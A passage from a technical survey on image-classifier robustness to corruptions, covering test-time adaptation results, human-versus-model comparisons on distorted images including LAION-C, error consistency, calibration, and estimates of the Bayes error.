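where *B* is the batch size, $\bar{p}$ now stands for the batch's average probabilities for all classes and π for the estimated class shares. The first term is Tent's objective. The second penalizes a batch whose predictions concentrate on a few classes, and CAMA chooses λ so that neither term dominates.

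The table gives accuracy at severity 5 for one version of CLIP. Of the rival methods, Mint (2025) spreads the image representations apart, ClipTTA (2025) replaces the entropy objective, and BATCLIP (2025) also aligns the images of each predicted class with that class's name.

| Test | No adaptation | Tent | Best rival | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, noise only | 44.7% | 24.0% | 64.9% (Mint) | 71.3% |
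| CIFAR-10-C | 61.2% | 62.0% | 73.9% (BATCLIP) | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.8% | 38.0% | 44.5% (Mint) | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.5% | 25.2% | 32.4% (Mint) | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption after another without a reset | 61.2% | 10.4% | 75.9% (ClipTTA) | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions shuffled together | 61.0% | 59.0% | 68.1% (BATCLIP) | 74.1% |

Tent slightly improves the average on CIFAR-10-C because its gains on weather and digital corruptions outweigh its collapse on noise. If the model isn't reset between corruptions, its accuracy eventually falls to about chance. CAMA also improves accuracy on shuffled corruptions, where new means and variances barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy, so adaptation doesn't always require a batch with one shared corruption.

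These tests suit CAMA in that their classes are about equally common and its estimate π always stays close to equal shares. When Kang and Guo ordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together, CAMA's accuracy fell to 56.0%, lower than its rivals'. Mixing in stored images from earlier batches raised it to 67.2%, the best result in that test.

A network that avoids collapse can still be overconfident. The "calibrated" in CAMA's full name refers to the estimated class shares, and Kang and Guo compare the methods by accuracy. The entropy term still rewards certainty on every image, while the other term depends only on the average over a batch. CAMA classifies about 35% of ImageNet-C images correctly. At that accuracy, a network could satisfy both terms by spreading completely certain predictions evenly over the classes, and its confidence would be about 65 percentage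 points too high.

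## Human observers as the standard, and the LAION-C experiment

People can recognize objects in noisy or blurred photographs without having practised on that kind of damage. In early laboratory tests they did this much better than neural networks, so researchers treated human accuracy as the standard for robust networks. The best models now outperform people on many kinds of distorted images, so human accuracy can no longer serve as the best achievable score on them.

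### People and networks in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues, who trained the single-distortion networks described in the previous section, also measured how well people recognize distorted photographs. They ran twelve experiments, one for each type of distortion, and collected 82,880 responses in a dark laboratory. Most experiments had five or six observers. Each trial had three steps:

1. The observer saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds.
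2. A noise pattern replaced it for another 200 milliseconds. This limits feedback between brain areas, which the networks in the comparison don't have.
3. The observer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 everyday categories. A missed answer counted as wrong.

The three networks (ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-19) had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To get answers in the same 16 categories, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the classes within each category, such as the many breeds of dog.

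People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and on images with inverted colours. People were slightly better at low contrast and far better on uniform noise, blur and rotated images. The networks also made different kinds of errors. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, while people spread their wrong answers fairly evenly across the categories.

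Geirhos and colleagues point out that people had no earlier exposure to many of these distortions, so human results show that good performance on unfamiliar distortions is possible in principle. Human accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what is achievable, because if people classify 70% of the images correctly, the images contain enough information to classify at least 70% of them. Networks trained on a single distortion exceeded human accuracy on that distortion, so it is not a strict upper limit. Human accuracy was a target for networks without such training, and none of the three came close to it on noise or blur.

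### The 2021 follow-up

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 models, 90 observers and 85,120 trials. Twelve of the 17 image sets contained the earlier distortions. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Observers again saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

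This time some models did better than people. A Vision Transformer pretrained on 14 million images scored 73.3%, which the study reports is above the human average, though it plots that average without giving the number. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, reached 82.9%, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy.

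The averages leave out distortion levels at which people got less than 20% right. This favours people, so it can't explain why the models scored higher. The short viewing time, however, puts people at a disadvantage, and the researchers note that they might do better with more time.

People were still more robust on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred images. The 2023 review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* confirms that no network in these tests came close to human robustness to blur. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses the same human data, comparing them with the errors of 31 models.

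### Is ImageNet-C still unfamiliar?

The 2021 results leave open whether the models with the most training data had learned to handle new kinds of damage or had already seen the damage in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the second explanation is a serious problem for ImageNet-C. The 15 corruptions in the test are new to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably already seen noisy, foggy and heavily compressed ones.

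They give three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

Second, they measured how far each benchmark is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The method runs both sets of images through a network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

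$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Models that all do well on ImageNet-C differ widely in how well they do on LAION-C.

The search is the most direct evidence, although it doesn't show how common such pictures are. They may not need to be common, since Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a few similar images are enough. The FID is only indirect evidence because it compares whole collections. A small share of foggy pictures would hardly affect it, even if there were enough of them for a model to learn about fog. The third kind of evidence is the weakest, since a test can also be hard because its distortions remove more information.

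If Li and colleagues are right, a web-trained model's low mCE is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new kind of corruption. The score is still useful to someone whose camera produces blurred pictures, because that person needs accuracy on blur, even if the model learned it from blurred examples.

### How LAION-C works

LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur even in web images:

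- Mosaic replaces each tile of a picture with a patch from another photograph that has a similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short vertical strokes.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the squares in a 14-by-14 grid, in an alternating pattern.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares, stars and other figures.
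- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 in each of 16 categories. They had excluded photographs that showed objects from two categories. This produced about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models on these images and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset.

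For the human comparison, 19 students each classified 600 images, 11,400 in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. Each student worked on two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each.

### Human and model accuracy

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The "best model" is the most accurate of the 16 vision models in the paper's detailed results. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that Li and colleagues trained on the distortions themselves, as described below.

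| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Model trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 67.4% |
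| **All six** | **47.0%** | **55.2%** | **67.5%** | **87.7%** |

The 67.5% in the bottom row is the score of a single model, the largest EVA, which learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The 55.2% is the average of the best person's score on each of the six distortions, because nobody worked on all six. This favours people, but the model still leads by 12 points. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person. ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%.

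The models' overall lead comes from three distortions: Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On these, the best model is between 18 and 41 points ahead of the best person. On the other three, the difference is less than 5 points, and the best person is ahead on Mosaic and, by half a point, on Glitched. Neither of those two leads is reliable, because only about six people worked on each distortion and, with 300 images per person, chance can move a score by two or three points. The highest of six scores also tends to come from someone who was lucky.

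### "Can LAION-C Be Solved?"

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the models are weak or that the distortions destroy the information needed to classify the images. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took a large Vision Transformer pretrained on 2 billion LAION images, fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied, and tested it on the benchmark.

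The model's average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 87.7% after the extra training, which removed about 71% of its errors. Most of the original errors therefore came from unfamiliarity with the distortions, not from missing information. The gains were largest at the strongest distortion levels. At level 5, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on Vertical Lines and from 47.1% to 93.4% on Glitched. At the same level, it reached only 47.7% on Mosaic and 14.3% on Stickers, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The experiment can't show whether a better model could classify those images or whether they no longer contain enough information to identify the category.

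Li and colleagues describe the scores after this training as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. But in their own results for Luminance Checkerboard, a smaller Vision Transformer without the extra training beat the specially trained one, 98.6% to 97.8%. "Lower bound", the term that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2018 for a specialized network, is more accurate. The experiment shows that at least 87.7% is possible, and a larger model or better training might achieve more.

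Some of the published figures also conflict. The paper gives the model's accuracy on Geometric Shapes before the extra training as 64.4%, but its results for the five levels average 12.3%. For Stickers, the two figures are 24.6% and 45.4%. The scores after training agree better, with the largest difference on Stickers (67.4% versus 61.0%). Their average is 86% or 88%, depending on the table. These differences don't change the conclusion that most of the images are solvable.

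### Why human accuracy is no longer an upper limit

Human accuracy is below the best achievable accuracy on all six distortions, because at least one model beats the best person on each. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best person had an error rate of 36.6% and the best model 1.4%, so the images contain much more usable information than people extract from them. On Mosaic and Glitched, only the specially trained model beats the best person, by 23 and 18 points respectively.

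The choice of reference score greatly affects claims about closing a gap. On LAION-C, ResNet-50 has an error of 80.1% and the largest EVA has 32.5%. The table shows what share of the gap EVA closes under each of four reference scores.

| Reference score | Error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 59% |
| Model trained on the distortions | 12.3% | 70% |
| Best person on each distortion | 44.8% | 135% |
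| Average person | 53.0% | 176% |

A paper that used people as its standard could report that the problem was solved. But EVA still misclassifies almost a third of the images, while the specially trained model misclassifies only about an eighth.

Human accuracy is still informative where people do better than models, because a network that misses a blurred object people can recognize has room to improve. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) suggests that such cases remained common on more ordinary corruptions. It tested 7,718 people online with 14 corruptions and found no model that fully matched them across the whole range of corruption strengths. Matching people across that range is a stricter requirement than beating their average, and *LAION-C* included stronger models, so the two studies don't directly contradict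 each other.

### Limits of the comparison

The LAION-C participants had more time than the observers in the earlier studies, but their viewing time was still limited. Someone with a minute to look might find the outline of a dog under the stickers. The scores therefore measure quick recognition by students, and the highest accuracy people could reach is unknown.

Using 16 categories makes the test possible for people, most of whom couldn't identify the hundred or so dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also makes the test easier, since guessing is right 6.25% of the time instead of 0.1%. The specially trained model classified 99.2% of the undamaged images correctly. Human scores on 16 categories can't be converted into an error rate on 1,000 classes, so they don't provide a reference score for mCE.

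The difficulty levels are a larger problem. Li and colleagues tuned them so that, at the strongest level, either people or a ViT-B (a medium-sized Vision Transformer) could only guess. If they had tuned every distortion on only one of the two, that one's average would have been low by design. The overall averages of 47.0% and 67.5% therefore partly reflect the choice of distortions and levels.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examines an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or shrank photographs until most people no longer recognized the object. Around that point, a tiny reduction lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points but machine recognition by only 14, which seemed to reveal a basic difference between them. When a network chose the crops instead, the network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one,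 so the observer used to choose the crops appears more sensitive to further reduction.

People and models may also solve different problems. At the strongest corruption level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object and the geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models then rely on what remains of the background, such as water around a boat. Such guesses count as correct and show that the image still contains information about its label, but they would be less useful to someone who needs to know whether there is a boat in the water.

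### Errors on different images

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. To measure this, both the 2021 study and *LAION-C* use error consistency, also called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

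In the 2021 comparison of 52 models, Noisy Student and people were both right or both wrong on 76% of the images, about the same as for CLIP. But much of Noisy Student's agreement came from its high accuracy. Its error consistency with people, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.17, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.28 for CLIP, the highest of any model. Geirhos and colleagues found that people agreed with one another considerably more than with any model.

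On LAION-C the values reached at most about 0.45, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. Their data can't show how closely people agree with one another, because only one person saw each image. They also seem to have pooled all the levels, which makes their values hard to compare with those from 2021. Pooling raises the values because people and models both tend to succeed on easy images and fail on hard ones.

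Different errors also imply that the best achievable score is higher than either classifier's own score. Suppose a person gets 50% of the images right, a model gets 70% right, and their error consistency is 0.3. Chance agreement is 50%, so the actual agreement is 65%:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 42.5% | 7.5% |
| Person wrong | 27.5% | 22.5% |

The person is right on a quarter of the images that the model misses. Anyone who always knew which of the two to trust would have an error rate of 22.5%, compared with the model's 30%. In practice nobody knows this for every image, and some of the person's correct answers are lucky guesses. But a person who is less accurate than the model can still help it, especially if both can tell when they are unsure.

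### No human standard for calibration

No one appears to have published an ECE or RMS calibration error for people classifying corrupted photographs. Human observers therefore provide a reference score for accuracy but not for calibration.

Researchers have recorded people's confidence on such images, but not as probabilities. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), 145 people sorted noisy ImageNet photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They gave about 7,200 answers at each of two noise levels. Ratings like these can show whether people are right more often when they feel more certain, but not whether they are overconfident. For example, people might be right on 85% of the images they rate "high". They are well calibrated if "high" means 85% to them, but 10 points too confident if it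 means 95%.

The study combines the ratings with a network's probabilities by fitting a statistical model adapted from the framework in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). The model learns from the data how the ratings relate to correct answers, so its probabilities can't be used to infer what the participants meant by "high". *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examined how 60 people form their confidence when choosing among eight options, but used digits instead of photographs.

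To measure human calibration, researchers would have to ask for a confidence percentage with each answer and collect many answers. With bins of 100 answers and an accuracy of 47%, the LAION-C average, a perfectly calibrated person could still have an expected RMS calibration error of up to 5% by chance. Each participant saw 300 images per distortion, which would fill only three such bins.

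## The error that no classifier can avoid

Human observers and specially trained networks show that a certain accuracy is possible on corrupted images, but a better classifier might exceed both. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could reach. It belongs to a classifier that knows the true probability of every class for every image and always picks the likeliest one:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right]$$

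Suppose seven pictures of cats and three of dogs look identical after heavy blurring. The best answer is "cat" every time, which is wrong for three of the ten. A larger network or more training images wouldn't help, because nothing left in the pictures separates the cats from the dogs. Uncorrupted images can be ambiguous too. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a photograph of what looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog.

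Corruption can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. Anyone who has the clean image could corrupt it first and then apply the best classifier for corrupted images, so the best classifier for clean images must do at least as well. If the corruption destroys information about the class, no classifier can achieve zero error on the corrupted images, and it may also be impossible to match the Bayes error on clean images.

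### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a classifier receives a single number *x* for each image, and two classes are equally common. *x* follows a bell curve centred at −1 in the first class and +1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The best rule is to choose the second class whenever *x* is above 0. This rule fails when *x* falls on the wrong side of 0, which is two standard deviations from each centre. That happens for 2.3% of images, which is the Bayes error.

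Now a corruption adds independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add up to 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12. The best boundary is still 0, but it is now 0.89 standard deviations from each centre, so the Bayes error rises to 18.6%.

The correct confidence follows from the heights of the two curves at *x*. With variance σ², the logarithm of their ratio, called the log-odds, is

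$$\log\frac{p(\text{second} \mid x)}{p(\text{first} \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

This equals 8*x* on clean images and 1.6*x* on corrupted ones. A classifier built for clean images still uses 8*x* on corrupted images, so at *x* = 0.5 it is 98% confident but right only 69% of the time.

| | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 2.3% | 18.6% |
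| Error of the clean classifier | 2.3% | 18.6% |
| Correct log-odds | 8*x* | 1.6*x* |
| Average confidence of the clean classifier | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Its ECE | 0% | 14.4% |
| Its ECE at a temperature of 5 | – | 0% |

(The ECE values assume an unlimited test set and very narrow groups.)

The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 changes 8*x* to the correct 1.6*x* and makes the classifier perfectly calibrated on corrupted images. Its accuracy stays the same, and was already the best achievable. Its Brier score for the predicted class falls from 0.161 to 0.130, the lowest any classifier can reach. Zero is therefore the right reference for calibration error in this example, apart from chance variation, but no classifier can reach zero classification error or a Brier score of zero.

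The reference matters just as much for a less accurate classifier. If a new method lowers the error on these corrupted images from 30% to 24%, it closes 20% of the gap to zero, 22% of the gap to the clean error of 2.3%, and more than half of the gap to the Bayes error.

### Why real corruptions need not behave this way

In this unusually simple example, the classes are equally common and have the same spread, and the noise is the same for both. The best boundary therefore stays at 0, and the correct log-odds shrink by a constant factor. Other corruptions break this pattern in different ways.

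A corruption that adds exactly 1 to every measurement destroys no information. The two centres move to 0 and 2, and a classifier with its boundary at 1 would still have an error of 2.3%. But the clean classifier keeps its boundary at 0 and gets half of the first class wrong, for an overall error of 25%. No temperature can fix this, because the predicted classes are wrong. Subtracting 1 from each measurement fixes it completely, and unlabelled images are enough to find the shift, since their average moves from 0 to 1. Test-time adaptation can repair this kind of damage by using new means and variances.

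Unequal class frequencies also change the result. If the second class is nine times as common as the first, the best boundary moves from −0.27 on clean images to −1.37 on noisy ones. The correct log-odds change from 8*x* + 2.2 to 1.6*x* + 2.2. No single temperature can make this change, because dividing by 5 to correct the coefficient of *x* would also shrink the 2.2.

Even with equally common classes, noise can change which answer is best. Zhang and Sun took two artificial datasets, each with two classes and two measurements per example, and spread every point evenly over a small surrounding square, which has the same effect as adding independent noise. They prove that this smoothing never lowers the Bayes error. It rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on the first dataset, Moons, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the second, Chan. In the central region of Chan, the most likely class changed. A classifier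 that kept its old boundary would therefore make avoidable errors there, unlike the clean classifier in the worked example.

Real corruptions probably combine these effects. Brightening a photograph slightly is mostly reversible, but once several shades have turned pure white, no classifier can tell them apart.

### Estimating the Bayes error from human labels

For real photographs nobody knows the true class probabilities. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error of two-class problems from soft labels, which give each image a probability instead of a definite class. If $\eta_i$ is the probability that image *i* belongs to the first class, the estimate is

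$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(\eta_i, 1-\eta_i)$$

For five images with probabilities of 100%, 98%, 90%, 60% and 5%, the smaller shares are 0%, 2%, 10%, 40% and 5%, and the estimate is their average, 11.4%. The method doesn't require the images or a trained classifier.

One source of soft labels is CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, such as animals and artefacts, and found that a Vision Transformer had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. To check whether the network had benefited from test images that duplicate its training images, they tried it on a newly collected test set, where it also beat the estimate.

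The more likely cause is a difference between the two sets of labels. The CIFAR-10 images came from searches for class names and were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so the original labels partly reflect information lost in the shrinking. The people who labeled the images for CIFAR-10H saw only the small versions and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H answers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher.

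They also collected several labels per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The estimated Bayes error there was 3.48%, and an 18-layer residual network had an error of 3.85% on labels drawn from the same answers. If the estimate is right, less than 0.4 percentage points of that error is avoidable.

The estimate is also too low on average because each image has a limited number of labels. If an image is truly a 50–50 case, 50 people will rarely split exactly in half, and the smaller group averages only 44%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that with 50 labels per image this bias is at most 0.28 percentage points on the two-class version of CIFAR-10. The earlier bound was 55.7 points, more than the largest possible Bayes error for two classes. However, 0.28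 points is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error of 0.05%.

To correct for people who are less certain than they should be, Ushio and colleagues also use the original label of each image:

1. Sort the images by the share of people who chose the first class.
2. Fit a curve that never falls to the original labels, coded as 1 for the first class and 0 for the second.
3. Use the height of the curve at each image as its corrected probability, and apply the formula above.

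This requires people to rank the images correctly, from least to most likely to belong to the first class, but the percentages they assign can be wrong. Calibrated percentages alone would not be enough. If two equally common classes are perfectly separable, assigning 50% to every image is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true error is zero.

Since the true Bayes error is unknown, the researchers tested their estimates by adding known amounts of label noise. Replacing a share ρ of the labels with coin flips changes the Bayes error to ρ/2 plus (1 − ρ) times its old value. If the best known classifier has an error of 4%, the original Bayes error is at most 4%, so with 40% of the labels replaced, the new one must lie between 20% and 22.4%. Averaged over all noise levels, estimates from the rising curve missed the allowed range by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10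 and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Estimates from beta calibration, another common recalibration method, missed it by 2.4 and 8.8 points.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the approach to two scores used when classes differ greatly in size. Their method also covers only two classes, so it can't yet be applied directly to CIFAR-10, which has ten, or ImageNet, which has 1,000.

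### Limits on robustness to small perturbations

Zhang and Sun's main results concern certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier provably labels correctly along with every slightly altered version of them. An image close to the boundary between two classes can't meet this condition, even if the classifier labels the original correctly. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel may change by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The best training method reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023.

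*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) relaxes the condition by letting the answer change for up to 10% of an image's altered versions. This raises the limit for CIFAR-10 by more than 27 points, and the best existing method comes within 0.2 points of it. Zhang and Sun also prove that the best classifier under this definition gives each image the most common answer among its altered versions.

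Neither limit applies to CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. The limits assume that a network must give the same answer for every small change to an image, while these benchmarks average results over particular corruptions, most of which change the image far more. A network can therefore score well on the benchmarks and poorly when its answer must stay the same under every small change. The best CIFAR-10-C result in the section on AugMix was 93.5% accuracy, well above 67.49%.

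The 67.49% is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because Zhang and Sun had to estimate how densely each class fills the space of possible images, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. They report Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using Ishida and colleagues' method. Siedel and colleagues' network has a clean error of 3.0% on CIFAR-10, slightly below that range, so the mismatch between the two sets of labels probably affects these estimates as well.

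### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A classifier can also lose points because the label is wrong. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) distinguishes these annotation errors from images that contain too little information, such as satellite pictures in which a gas station is hard to recognize.

If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong in ways that nobody could predict from the images, a classifier that recognizes every object has an error of 2%. ImageNet-C reuses each image's label for all 75 corrupted copies, so each wrong label counts 75 times, and this classifier would have an mCE of 2.6 instead of 0. If it correctly gave every answer with 100% confidence, a calibration measurement would still show it as 2 points overconfident.

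Predictable mistakes have the opposite effect. If the annotators mislabelled one breed of dog in both the training and test images, a network can learn to repeat the mistake and score higher by doing so. The lowest possible error on the published labels can therefore be smaller than the share of wrong labels.

Zhang and Sun note that more than a third of CIFAR-10 images received differing labels in CIFAR-10H. Accidental mistakes alone could produce this much disagreement, so it doesn't show that a third of the images are ambiguous. If 50 people each pick a wrong class by accident 1% of the time, about 39% of clear images will receive at least one differing label.

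The best classifiers give a firmer limit, because the unavoidable error can be no higher than the error they achieve. In separating animals from artefacts, the Vision Transformer has an error of 0.05%, or 5 of the 10,000 test images. Hardly any CIFAR-10 labels can therefore confuse the two groups, unless the network has learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes. With all ten classes, the 3.0% clean error is an upper limit on the error caused by wrong and ambiguous labels together.

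The lowest clean error on ImageNet in the earlier comparison of large models was 10.7%, so the unavoidable error can't be much larger than that. Li and colleagues' specially trained model had an error of only 0.8% on undamaged ImageNet photographs, but it had to choose among only 16 broad categories, and photographs showing objects from two categories at once were excluded. Much of the 10.7% therefore probably comes from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and from photographs with several objects but only one accepted label. These figures limit how much effect bad labels can have, but counting the bad labels would require experts to check the photographs again and record every label that fits.

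### What an estimate for corrupted images would take

There seems to be no published estimate of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Collecting 50 labels per image, following the approach of CIFAR-10H, would take 37.5 million labels for CIFAR-10-C and 187.5 million for ImageNet-C. A sample would be enough to estimate the average error, and using 500 images for each corruption and severity would take about 1.9 million labels for each dataset. If the soft labels were correct, a two-class estimate from 500 images would be within about 3 points of the truth with 95% probability. Each person should see only one version of a photograph, since anyone who had seen a clearer copy would already know the answer.

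The harder problem is that people can miss information that a classifier uses, as they did on LAION-C's Luminance Checkerboard. Soft labels from people would greatly overstate the Bayes error on such images. The correction by Ushio and colleagues works only if people rank the images correctly, and they can't rank images that all look equally unrecognizable to them. The method would also need to be extended to more than two classes.

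Until then, the best classifiers give a rough upper limit on the Bayes error. On CIFAR-10-C, its average can't be much above 6.5%, the error of the best network in the section on AugMix. Using 6.5% instead of zero as the reference raises AugMix's share of the gap for the average of four networks from 47% to 65%, and any Bayes error above 1.5% would put the share over half. The uncertainty matters much less on ImageNet-C, where using DINOv3's score of 19.6 as the reference raises AugMix's share from 6% to only 8%, or to about 9% if that score is a plain average error rather than an mCE.
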